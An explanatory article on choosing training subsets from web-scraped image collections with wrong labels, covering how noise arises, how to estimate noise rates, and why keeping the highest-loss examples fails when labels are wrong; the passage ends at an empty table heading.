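# Selecting training data from web-scraped image collections with wrong labels

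## Web-scraped training sets and what it means to select from them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tree frog" or "car wheel". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set, a large collection of pictures that are each labeled with a class. For ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, people checked the labels by hand. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have also built training sets by sending class names to a search engine and downloading the results. Each picture is labeled with the class name used in the search, and nobody checks whether the label is correct.

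The best-known collection of this kind is WebVision. To build it, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017, *WebVision Database*) turned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K into 1,631 search queries and gathered 2.4 million images from Google Image Search and Flickr. The images were useful for training without any cleaning. AlexNet, an early deep network, correctly classified 57.0% of WebVision's hand-checked validation images after training on WebVision, and 52.6% after training on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet's validation images, it scored 47.6% after training on WebVision and 56.8% after training on ImageNet-1K. WebVision has almost twice as many images as ImageNet-1K, which makes up for some of its wrong labels.

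Wrong labels, known as label noise, are common in web-scraped training sets. The noise rate is the share of examples with wrong labels. Anyone who wants to train on only part of a web collection has to choose that part, usually without knowing which labels are wrong.

### How a search query becomes a label

Li and colleagues downloaded up to 2,000 images per query from Flickr and usually 600 to 1,000 from Google, and labeled each image with its query's class. The label therefore comes from the query that returned the image, not directly from what the image shows.

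If a search for "tree frog" returns a photograph of a tree frog, the photograph gets a correct label. The search might also return a photograph of a bullfrog from a web page that discusses both animals. Bullfrog is another of the 1,000 classes, so the picture belongs in the collection under a different label, and this error is called a label swap. The search might also return a map of where tree frogs live. No class covers maps, so the map has no correct label and is an outlier.

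Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) state the distinction formally in *FoPro*. Let *y* be the label an image received, *y\** its true class, and 1 to *C* the classes on the list. A mislabeled image (*y* ≠ *y\**) is a label swap if *y\** is one of the *C* classes, and an outlier if it is not. Swaps are also called closed-set or in-distribution noise, and outliers are also called open-set or out-of-distribution noise. Some method might recover the correct label of a swap, but an outlier has to be dropped because no class on the list fits it.

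Ambiguous queries produce both kinds of error. "Crane" names two ImageNet classes, a bird and a machine, and a search for the word alone returns pictures of each. Li and colleagues could notice this because both meanings were on the class list, and they changed the queries to "crane bird" for the bird and to "crane truck" and "crane tower" for the machine. When a word's other meaning is not a class, the list does not reveal the ambiguity, and the unwanted pictures come in as outliers.

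Some pictures fit more than one label. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid people to label CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and compared their answers with the official labels. For several pictures of a man holding a flatfish, annotators tended to choose "man". The official label is "flatfish", so their answer counts as an error even though the man is plainly there. A noise rate always depends a little on which labels are treated as correct.

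### Class probability, loss, gradient norm and embedding

A selection rule decides which examples a network trains on. Most rules score each example and keep those with the highest or lowest scores. The scores come from a few quantities computed for each image with a partly trained network.

A classifier first computes a probability between 0 and 1 for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. With three classes, for example, the classifier might give a picture 0.7 for "tree frog", 0.2 for "bullfrog" and 0.1 for "tailed frog".

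The loss is a single number that measures how badly these probabilities fit the label, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make it smaller. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. If the label is "tree frog", the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the label is "tailed frog", it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A wrong label on an easy picture therefore produces a high loss. But the loss is also 2.30 if the label "tailed frog" is correct and the network has mistaken the animal for a tree frog because the picture was taken in poor light and at an odd angle. A correctly labelled picture that the network is unsure of or gets wrong is called a hard example. Hard examples and mislabelled pictures can both have a high loss, so the loss alone is not enough to tell them apart.

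The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how much the loss on this example would change if the parameter moved slightly. The gradient norm is the length of that list (the square root of the sum of the squares), and it measures how strongly one example pushes on the network. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) show in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that the label enters the gradient only through the vector of class probabilities minus the label, where the label is 1 for the named class and 0 elsewhere. With the label "tree frog" that vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with length 0.37. With "tailed frog" it is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), with length 1.16. The full gradient norm also depends on the rest of the network, but this vector is about three times as long for the label that disagrees with the prediction.

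An embedding is the list of numbers, often a few hundred or more, that a network computes from a picture before it computes class probabilities. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists, so the distance between two embeddings roughly measures how similar two pictures are. Selection rules use these distances to find near-duplicates and to check that every part of the collection is represented. Computing embeddings requires no labels from the collection, and the network can be one that somebody else has already trained. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent shift towards embeddings from large general-purpose image models.

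### Collecting, filtering and pruning

"Selecting data" can mean several jobs. Collecting data means choosing the queries and websites, which determines which errors get in. Filtering errors means finding wrongly labelled examples and removing or repairing them to make the trained network more accurate. How much to remove depends on the noise rate. Data pruning, or coreset selection, means choosing a smaller subset to save computing while losing as little accuracy as possible, and how much to remove depends on the computing available. *A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats wrong labels and the computation needed for training as separate problems with largely separate methods.

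Moser and colleagues define the pruning task as finding the subset *S* of a training set *T*, no larger than a fraction 1 − α of *T*, such that a network trained on *S* has the lowest expected loss on new examples. The pruning ratio α is the share of *T* discarded, so a pruning ratio of 80% means keeping 20%. Some papers report the pruning ratio and others the share kept, which makes results tables easy to misread. The definition assumes that every label in *T* is correct, but web collections contain wrong labels, so the network trains on noisy labels and is tested on clean ones.

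Nobody can try every subset, because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 images out of 100, and each would need its own training run. Selection methods score the examples instead, and they have to beat uniform selection, which picks examples at random with equal chances and needs almost no computation. Uniform selection can be hard to beat on large collections with many near-repeats, according to Moser and colleagues, though it tends to fall behind once the pruning ratio passes about 90%. It also leaves the noise rate roughly unchanged. If 40% of the labels in a collection are wrong, about 40% of the labels in a random subset will be wrong too. A scoring rule that raises this percentage has to make up for the added noise by improving the subset in some other way.

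Filtering and pruning can favour opposite kinds of images. In a simplified example, a collection has 100,000 images, 30,000 of them mislabelled, and the budget is 20,000. Every mislabelled image has a higher loss than every correctly labelled one. Someone who filters for clean labels keeps the 20,000 images with the lowest loss, which are all correctly labelled but leave the network the least to learn. Liu and colleagues point out that such examples produce small gradients, which slows learning, and that the subset may lack the variety a network needs to do well on new images. Someone who prunes as if the data were clean keeps the 20,000 images with the highest loss, because hard examples usually teach the most, and all of these are mislabelled. Selecting uniformly at random gives about 14,000 correctly labelled images and 6,000 mislabelled ones.

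In real data, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlap, so the outcome is seldom this stark, but rules that keep the hardest examples can still do much worse than random selection. The images worth selecting are the hard, correctly labelled ones, and their losses are close to those of mislabelled images. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015) noted in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* that data-cleaning methods had trouble telling the two apart and could remove too much. Research on pruning took up the problem later. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023) remarked in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy* that pruning for training methods designed to withstand wrong labels had received little attention.

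### Regular patterns first, wrong labels later

Loss can help identify wrong labels only because networks tend to fit correctly labeled examples before wrongly labeled ones. Partway through training, loss is therefore usually higher on the wrongly labeled examples. A large network can eventually fit any labels, even random ones, and by then its loss is low on every training example.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, showed this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted much of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Liu and colleagues changed 40% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and examined the mislabelled pictures. Early in training, their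 network predicted the true class for many of these pictures, despite being trained on wrong labels. Later it predicted the wrong labels instead, which researchers call memorisation.

The vector of probabilities minus label explains why. At the start, the network's probabilities are much the same for every picture, so all examples push with similar strength, and the correct labels have the stronger combined push because they are the majority. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, adds that pushes from wrong labels tend to cancel because they are inconsistent, while those from correct labels in the same class agree. As the network learns, the vector shrinks towards zero for correctly labelled examples and grows for mislabelled ones. Eventually the mislabelled examples dominate, and the network starts to memorise their labels. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs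 even in a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, provided the clouds are tight enough and there are slightly fewer dimensions than examples.

In newer experiments, too, networks learn the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), simple networks took a median of 18 epochs (passes through the training set) to fit clean data completely, and 113 to 122 when some labels were wrong. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order for language models learning addition. By step 4,000, the models correctly answered nearly all the sums that had only a wrong answer in the training data, and they memorised the wrong answers afterwards.

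Many selection methods train a network briefly, treat a low loss as a sign of a correct label, and select images before the network starts to memorise wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this idea a cornerstone of methods for learning from noisy labels. Park and colleagues, for example, computed their scores after ten epochs on most of their collections.

However, networks do not always fit correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones early in training, on arithmetic tasks and handwritten digits. Those networks used the whole training set for every update, whereas image classifiers normally use small random batches, so the result probably matters little in practice.

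Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* that networks "may not learn patterns first" when the wrong labels come from the web. They collected some 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images, most of them from Google searches, and used the mislabelled images to build training sets with noise rates from 0% to 80%. For comparison, they made sets with injected errors, meaning labels that the experimenter changes at random. They then measured how far accuracy fell from its peak to the end of training. The fall was large with injected errors and grew with the noise rate. It was much smaller with web errors, and close to zero on a collection of car models. This evidence is indirect, because the fall would also be small if memorising web errors simply did less harm, as it did in these experiments. Wei and colleagues offer more direct evidence from human mistakes. Their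 network memorised annotators' errors more readily than injected errors with the same overall pattern of confusion between classes, which they attribute to people mislabelling the pictures that really are misleading.

### The test collections

The source of the label errors therefore affects what an experiment can prove. Most of the evidence on selection under label noise comes from five collections, which Park and colleagues used side by side.

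| Collection | Contents | Noise rate | How the errors arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision | 2.4 million images, 1,000 classes | about a third, in a sample that annotators checked | search engines returned wrong or irrelevant pictures |
| Clothing-1M | 1 million images, 14 classes | about 38% | keywords in online sellers' text set the label |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 images, 10 classes | 9%, about 18% or 40%, depending on the version | paid annotators made mistakes |
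| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 images, 100 classes | about 40% | paid annotators made mistakes |
| ImageNet-1K with injected errors | 1.2 million images, 1,000 classes | 20% | experimenters moved labels to the next class on the list |

Most experiments on WebVision use only mini-WebVision, which contains the Google images for the first 50 classes, about 66,000 in total. Keeping 20% of them leaves roughly 13,000.

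In Clothing-1M, which Xiao and colleagues built, the typical error is a label swap between garments that look alike, as when a seller describes a hoodie as a windbreaker. For CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues had three people label each picture and used those labels to produce three error rates. A majority vote gives 9% errors, and one person's answer gives about 18%. For the 40% version, they took a wrong answer wherever any of the three had given one, so the mistakes are human but more frequent than an ordinary annotator's. In the ImageNet set, Park and colleagues picked 20% of each class at random and gave those images the label of the next class on the list, reasoning that neighbouring classes often belong to the same broad category.

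The CIFAR sets and ImageNet-1K have a trusted label for every training image, so an experimenter can count the errors a selection rule let through. WebVision and most of Clothing-1M lack trusted labels. But every image in the CIFAR sets and ImageNet-1K belongs to one of the classes, so the only possible error is a label from the wrong class. A rule can therefore do well on these sets without being tested on outliers, which are images that belong to none of the classes.

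## Estimating how noisy a web collection is, and in what way

WebVision's noise rate of about a third is an estimate made by people who looked at a sample of its images. The rate depends on the queries and the search engine, so each new collection needs its own check. Some training methods need the rate as an input because they discard that share of each batch as probably mislabelled. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, name WebVision as a collection whose rate is hard to estimate accurately.

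### What WebVision's annotators found

ImageNet-1K defines each of its 1,000 classes by one or more synonyms. Li and colleagues searched for each synonym separately, which gave 1,631 queries. They discarded Flickr pictures whose shorter side was under 500 pixels, set some pictures aside for testing, and deleted the 5,000 remaining pictures that most resembled the test pictures. This left 2,439,574 training images, 1,459,125 from Flickr and 980,449 from Google. Classes with many synonyms usually have more pictures, and class sizes range from 300 to more than 10,000.

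Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) report another repair in *WebVision Challenge*, besides the split of "crane" into a bird and a machine. They dropped "loggerhead" as a query for the loggerhead turtle because the word also names a bird. That bird is not an ImageNet class, so someone had to know both meanings to notice the ambiguity.

To measure the errors that remained, the team drew 200,000 pictures, 200 at random from each class, and asked three paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each picture's label was correct. About 66% of the pictures got two or three yes votes, and the team counted these as correctly labelled. About 20% got no yes votes, which leaves roughly 14% with one. The noise rate is therefore about 34% if the majority decides, and about 20% if an error requires all three annotators to reject the label.

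The 34% gives every class equal weight, because each contributed 200 pictures regardless of its size. Suppose a class of 10,000 pictures has 20% wrong labels and a class of 1,000 has 60%. The average of the two rates is 40%, but only 2,600 of the 11,000 pictures, or 24%, are mislabelled. The rate for a whole collection is the average of the class rates weighted by class size.

The share of correct labels varied widely between classes. In the cleanest, "tractor", 199 of the 200 labels were correct, and in the worst, "lighter", only 24 were. The synonyms for "lighter" include "light", and that query probably caused many of the errors, since a search for "light" can return lamps, sunsets or almost anything bright. An audit that recorded the query behind each picture could test this, and deleting one bad query might make the class usable. Otherwise the class has few usable pictures, which makes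 it harder to decide later how many to keep from each class.

Queries that ask for several things at once seem to produce noisier labels. In *Webly Supervised Multi-Label Recognition*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built Web-COCO by searching Google, Baidu and Bing for one or more of 80 object names, such as "person, car, bus". They labelled 20,000 of the 290,000 pictures by hand. Averaged over the 80 categories, only 46.1% of the pictures with a given keyword contained the object. Among pictures that did contain an object, 64.6% had its keyword, so the keywords also missed many objects that were present.

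### Label swaps and outliers

A "no" vote in the WebVision audit means only that the label is wrong, so it doesn't distinguish label swaps from outliers. Li and colleagues call all the rejected pictures outliers, which is a broader use of the word than the one here.

In *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021) drew three random samples of 2,000 pictures from mini-WebVision. They went through each sample twice, first to find the wrong labels and then to sort the mislabelled pictures into label swaps and outliers.

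| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1,441 | 1,440 | 1,335 | 70.3% |
| Outlier | 460 | 429 | 573 | 24.4% |
| Label swap | 98 | 130 | 91 | 5.3% |

Outliers outnumbered label swaps by more than four to one. Even a method that found and corrected every swap would lower the noise rate only from 29.7% to 24.4%, so cleaning this collection mostly means discarding images.

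With 6,000 pictures, chance has little effect on the averages. But the total is less certain than the table suggests, because the people sorting the pictures probably treated borderline cases differently from one sample to the next. The third sample has about 100 fewer correct labels than either of the others. If all three were random draws judged by the same standard, fewer than one in a thousand surveys would show a spread that wide.

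The split between outliers and label swaps also depends on the class list. Mini-WebVision contains only the first 50 classes on ImageNet's list, and the crane (the bird) is class 135. A photograph of a crane filed under one of those 50 is an outlier in mini-WebVision but a label swap in the full collection, so the share of swaps in all of WebVision may be higher than 5.3%. Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, write that outliers are by far the most common error in web collections, but they cite the 2021 study for this, so it is not independent evidence.

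Other collections have quite different mixtures of noise. Clothing-1M contains only label swaps, according to *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (2022), so a relabelling method could in principle repair every error in it. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had people check all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned business documents sorted into 16 types. They found that 5.2% of the documents fitted none of the types, 3.8% belonged to a different type, and 1.5% fitted several types including the one on the label. As in WebVision, the error rate varied widely by class, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

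Their procedure is a good model for auditing a web collection, though it was used on scanned documents rather than web photographs. Annotators worked from written criteria for each type and could mark a document as "unsure", and the project lead reviewed every "no" and every "unsure". The criteria needed revising throughout the two years of work. Recording "another class", "no class" and "several classes" separately takes little extra effort once somebody is looking at the picture, and it provides information that yes-or-no votes leave out.

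### How many pictures to check

If a random sample of *n* pictures has a share *p* of wrong labels, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 34% of the 200 checked pictures in a class have wrong labels, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.0335, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points. The true rate therefore probably lies between 27% and 41%. The formula assumes that the class is much larger than the sample. If the class has only 1,000 pictures, the margin shrinks to 5.9 points.

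For all 200,000 pictures together, the same formula gives a margin of 0.2 points, so sampling error is negligible for WebVision as a whole. The choice between counting majority votes and unanimous ones matters far more, because it changes the rate by 14 points.

Decisions about single classes require checking many more pictures. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many. At a noise rate of 34%, a margin of 5 points takes 345 pictures, 3 points takes 958, and 2 points takes 2,156, which is more than many classes contain. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a class with 30% wrong labels and one with 40% requires checking about 350 pictures in each. WebVision's 200 per class are plenty to distinguish the noise rates of "tractor" and "lighter" but too few to rank the classes in between.

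The simple formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. For "tractor", with one wrong label in 200, it gives a range from −0.5% to 1.5%, but a noise rate can't be negative. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends an exact interval instead, calculated from the probabilities of drawing each possible number of errors. For "tractor", the exact upper limit is about 2.8%.

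Often you only need to know whether a class is good enough. For this, Klie and colleagues use acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which an inspector checks part of a batch and then accepts or rejects all of it. In the version that needs the fewest checks, the inspector looks at one item at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This took up to half as many checks as estimating the error rate.

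Suppose a class should pass if 20% of its labels are wrong and fail if 40% are, with a 5% risk of a mistake in each case. The checker starts at zero, adds 0.71 for every wrong label and subtracts 0.29 for every correct one. The class fails when the score reaches +3 and passes when it reaches −3, so it can pass after eleven correct labels in a row or fail after five wrong ones. A class with a true rate of 20% or 40% takes about 30 pictures on average, and one with a true rate near 29% takes about 45. For 1,000 classes, that is 30,000 to 45,000 checks, compared with 345,000 to estimate every class's noise rate to within 5 percentage points. But the checker learns only which classes pass, not their noise rates.

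All these calculations assume independent draws and reliable judgements. Near-repeats, which are common in web collections, violate the first assumption, because twenty copies of one advertisement count as a single piece of evidence. Judgements may also be unreliable. Larson and Leach first sampled 1,000 documents of each type and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, not counting documents that fitted several types. A later check of every training document gave 9.0%, and the sampling error of the first estimate, about 0.4 points, is too small to explain the gap. They suspect that people who review a whole category notice more borderline documents and more recurring mistakes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports that only 18% of the human-annotated datasets in its survey came with an error rate, and almost all of those rates had a very wide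 margin of error.

### Estimates from a trained network

Letting a network find the errors takes much less work. The simplest estimate is the share of pictures whose label differs from the network's prediction. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this estimate in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* on collections with known true labels. After two epochs of training, the network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where 39.4% of the checked labels were wrong. After 40 epochs, they differed from only 0.6%, because the network had memorised the wrong labels.

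Confident learning avoids this problem by predicting each picture with a network that was not trained on it. It splits the collection into, say, four parts, trains a network on three of them, and uses it to predict the fourth, repeating this until every part has been predicted. For each class, it then computes the average probability that the networks give to the class on pictures with that label. A picture labelled "tree frog" counts as a probable bullfrog if its probability for "bullfrog" is above the bullfrog average. Counting these cases gives a table with the given labels in the rows and the estimated true labels in the columns. If 10% of a two-class collection falls in the cell "labelled tree frog, really bullfrog" and 5% in the opposite cell, the estimated noise rate is 15%. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes a variant that flags, for each error cell, the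 pictures whose probability for the suspected class most exceeds that for the given label.

Li, Fan and colleagues compared confident learning with their own method, which needs only one trained network. They compute the gradient for each picture and keep the relative sizes and signs of its components, which form a pattern across the network's parameters. They discard its overall size, which shrinks once the network has memorised a label. They then give the picture the label of the class whose average pattern is most similar, and flag the picture if the new label fits its pattern better than the old one. The next table shows the share of 5,000 training pictures that each method flagged, averaged over five runs.

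| Collection | Labels known to be wrong | Confident learning | Gradient patterns, 2 epochs | Gradient patterns, 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 5.8% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 16.5% | 14.4% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | 39.4% | 34.3% | 38.8% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 34.7% | 40.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100, official labels | 0% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
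| Food-101N, web labels | 19.2% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 13.1% |

On the CIFAR sets with human errors, confident learning underestimates the noise rate by 2 to 7 percentage points. The gradient method is very accurate after two epochs, and after 40 epochs it gives a lower bound. On Food-101N, a collection of food photographs with labels from the web, its early estimate is almost twice the true rate because the network has not yet learned the classes and still disagrees with about 35% of the labels, many of them correct. The best time to estimate the noise rate therefore varies between collections, and it is hard to identify without some images with checked labels.

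Confident learning appears to do best on Food-101N, with an estimated noise rate of 19.8% against a true 19.2%, but the agreement is mostly luck. Of the 5,000 pictures, about 960 had wrong labels. The method flagged about 990 pictures, but only about 455 of them (46%) were really mislabelled. The other 535 or so were false alarms, which nearly cancelled the roughly 505 errors it missed. Deleting the flagged pictures would remove more good ones than bad ones, so an accurate noise rate doesn't guarantee that a method can tell which pictures to remove.

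Web collections add two difficulties that the CIFAR sets do not have. The first is outliers, images that belong to none of the classes. Confident learning's table has no column for them, so it either counts an outlier as a swap or misses it. The second is that a search may return the same kind of wrong picture repeatedly, and a network then learns it as part of the class. RVL-CDIP contains hundreds of copies of a page with the words "image not available online", most of them labelled as advertisements. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including 11 with other labels. Any estimate based on disagreement between predictions and labels would treat most of these pages as correctly labelled. Larson and Leach conclude that automatic methods could not establish the collection's error rate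 and that people had to check it.

Albert, Ortego and colleagues tried to separate label swaps from outliers automatically. They reasoned that a well-trained network will confidently predict a different class for a swap but will be unsure about an outlier. Their measure averages the label and the predicted probabilities, then takes minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared entries. With 50 classes, the result is 0 if the network puts all its probability on the label, 0.69 if it puts all of it on another class, and about 1.33 if it spreads its probability evenly over all classes. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with 20% injected swaps and 20% injected outliers. The measure correctly ranked a random pair of one outlier and one other picture 92% of the time, against 81% for the loss. For swaps it did slightly worse than the loss, at 85% against 87%. Real web outliers are probably harder to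 detect, since Albert, Valmadre and colleagues found them harder to separate than injected ones. They attributed this to the faint resemblance to the class that made the search engine return these pictures.

Another option is an image-text model such as CLIP, which has learned from captioned pictures to score how well a text fits a picture. One compares each picture with all the class names and counts how often the best match differs from the label. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) uses models of this family for a related task, finding labels that are missing from test sets. Such a model has not trained on the collection's labels, so it cannot have memorised them. But it makes mistakes, for instance on pictures with several objects, as Xu and colleagues point out, and every mistake on a correctly labelled picture inflates the estimate.

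Suppose 34% of the labels are wrong, and the model disagrees with all of them and with a quarter of the correct ones. It will then disagree with 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.66, or about 50% of all labels. If *r* is this share and *e* is the share of correct labels that the model rejects, the true noise rate is (*r* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), here 34%. But estimating *e* requires pictures that people have checked. With 200 checked pictures, about 132 of them correctly labelled, the margin on *e* is 7.4 points. The corrected noise rate then has a margin of about 6.5 points, practically the same as from the 200 checks alone. The model saves work only if one checked sample can serve many classes, which requires *e* to be about the same in all of them.

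## Why keeping the hardest examples stops helping when labels are wrong

After estimating the noise rate, practitioners must choose which images to keep. Most pruning rules were developed on clean benchmarks, where discarding easy images and keeping hard ones worked well. Most of these rules measure difficulty by how badly the network's prediction fits the label, so wrong labels make their scores unreliable.

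### Five ways to score difficulty

The simplest score is each image's training loss under a partly trained network. A hard-first rule keeps the images with the highest loss.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proposed two scores for choosing training examples. One of them, GraNd, is the gradient norm of an image's loss early in training, averaged over several networks that start from different random parameters. The paper shows that leaving one example out of a training step changes the speed at which the loss on any other image falls by at most a constant times the gradient norm of the missing example. An example with a small GraNd score therefore has little influence at that point in training. An example with a large score could have a large influence, but the score doesn't show whether that influence helps or harms, so a mislabeled image can score high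 and make the network worse.

Their EL2N score is the length of the vector of class probabilities minus the label, again averaged over networks. It takes little compute because it needs only the network's predictions. It approximates GraNd when the rest of the gradient is about equally large for every image, which Paul and colleagues found to be roughly true after a few epochs. EL2N also worked better than GraNd for pruning.

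In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, which happen when the network gets an image wrong after getting it right the last time it came up in training. An image with the history right, wrong, right, wrong has two. The network never gets some images right, and Toneva and colleagues rank these above all the others.

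The version of the margin rule that Park and colleagues tested keeps the images with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities. It measures how undecided the network is and ignores the label.

### When hard examples help on clean labels

On clean data, many easy images are redundant. Toneva and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 five times and found that 15,628 of the 50,000 images, about 31%, were never forgotten, meaning that in every run the network kept classifying them correctly once it had learned them. Removing the least-forgotten 30% of images caused no real loss of accuracy, whereas removing images at random made accuracy fall quickly. Paul and colleagues found that an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) trained on the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores was slightly more accurate than one trained on all of it. On CIFAR-100, they could remove about a quarter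 of the images with little or no loss of accuracy.

This worked well only after some training and with scores averaged over about ten networks. The original version of the paper reported that GraNd also worked on untrained networks, but Kirsch, a researcher at Oxford, traced that result to a software bug. The corrected scores perform poorly before training.

Whether hard examples are the right ones to keep depends on how much data there is to begin with. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked this out for a perceptron, a very simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. In their model, a "teacher" perceptron with weights *T* labels *P* random inputs, each a list of *N* numbers, so the label *y* of an input *x* is the sign of *T*·*x*. A "probe" perceptron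 trains briefly on these examples and ends up with weights *J*. The margin of an example is then

*m* = *y*(*J*·*x*).

This margin uses the label, unlike the one in the margin rule. It is large and positive for easy examples, which lie far from the probe's decision boundary on the correct side, and small or negative for hard ones. The pruning rule keeps the fraction *f* of examples with the smallest margins, and a new perceptron trains on those alone.

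The best examples to keep depend on *P*/*N*, the number of examples per weight. When it is large, keeping the hardest examples clearly beats uniform selection, because the new perceptron can learn roughly where the boundary is anyway and the hard examples refine it. When it is small, keeping the hardest examples does worse than uniform selection, and keeping the easiest works best because they show roughly where the boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranked by EL2N.

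The theory also shows how a poor ranking limits the amount of data that can usefully be discarded. If the probe's weights point 10° away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further gain. At 20°, the limit is 46%. The labels in this model are always right, but a wrong label would reverse the sign of *y* and turn a margin of *m* into −*m*, so the easiest examples, if mislabeled, would be ranked as the hardest.

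*Coverage-Centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured both strategies on CIFAR-10 with its official labels, ranking the images by forgetting counts. A network trained on the full collection reached 95.2% accuracy.

| Share kept | Uniform selection | Hardest images | Easiest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 88.5% |
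| 30% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 62.7% | 81.0% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 34.0% | 80.6% |

Keeping the hardest half of the examples beats uniform selection, but keeping the hardest tenth does much worse. The easiest tenth does far better than the hardest, as the theory predicts, though it beats uniform selection by only about as much as results vary between runs. On ImageNet-1K, keeping the 10% of images with the highest EL2N scores gave 13.0% accuracy, against 52.3% for uniform selection. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to poor coverage, since such a small subset of hard images contains almost no ordinary pictures. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data is kept.

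Keeping the hardest examples can fail badly on small subsets even when every label is right. In any experiment on noisy labels that keeps only a tenth or a fifth of the data, the wrong labels and the small subset size can therefore both cause failure.

### How a mislabelled image gets to the top of the ranking

A network partway through training on ten classes might give an easy picture a probability of 0.9 for its true class and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine. It might give a hard picture only 0.3 for its true class, and an outlier, such as a map in a collection of animals, 0.1 for each class. The scores of a single network are as follows.

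| Picture | Probability of its label | Loss | EL2N | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Hard, correct label | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Outlier | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Easy, wrong label | 0.011 | 4.50 | 1.34 | 0.89 |

A rule that keeps the examples with the highest loss selects the mislabelled easy picture first, then the outlier, and only then the hard, correctly labelled picture it was designed to find. Ranking by EL2N gives the same order. Training widens the gap in loss at first. If the network becomes 99% sure of the easy picture's true class, the loss under the wrong label rises from 4.50 to 6.80. The gap closes only when the network starts to memorise wrong labels.

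The margin rule ignores the label, so a wrong label cannot raise an easy picture's rank. But the rule selects outliers first, so ignoring the label may not help much on a collection like mini-WebVision, where about a quarter of the images are outliers.

The harm also depends on how much of the collection the rule keeps. If the noise rate is *r* and the rule keeps a share *k*, mislabelled images can make up at most *r*/*k* of the subset. At a noise rate of 10%, they can make up a fifth of the subset when the rule keeps half the collection, and all of it when the rule keeps a tenth.

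### Ranking by loss during training

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues tested this most demanding case in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022). At each training step they drew 320 images at random, scored them with the current network and trained on the 32 with the highest scores. When they switched 10% of the labels at random, each draw contained about 32 wrong labels on average, enough to fill the batch. The table gives the final accuracies. The CIFAR runs used half of the usual training images. The runs on CINIC-10, a ten-class collection with 90,000 training images, selected 64 images out of 640 at each step.

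| Collection | Highest loss | Highest gradient norm | Uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|
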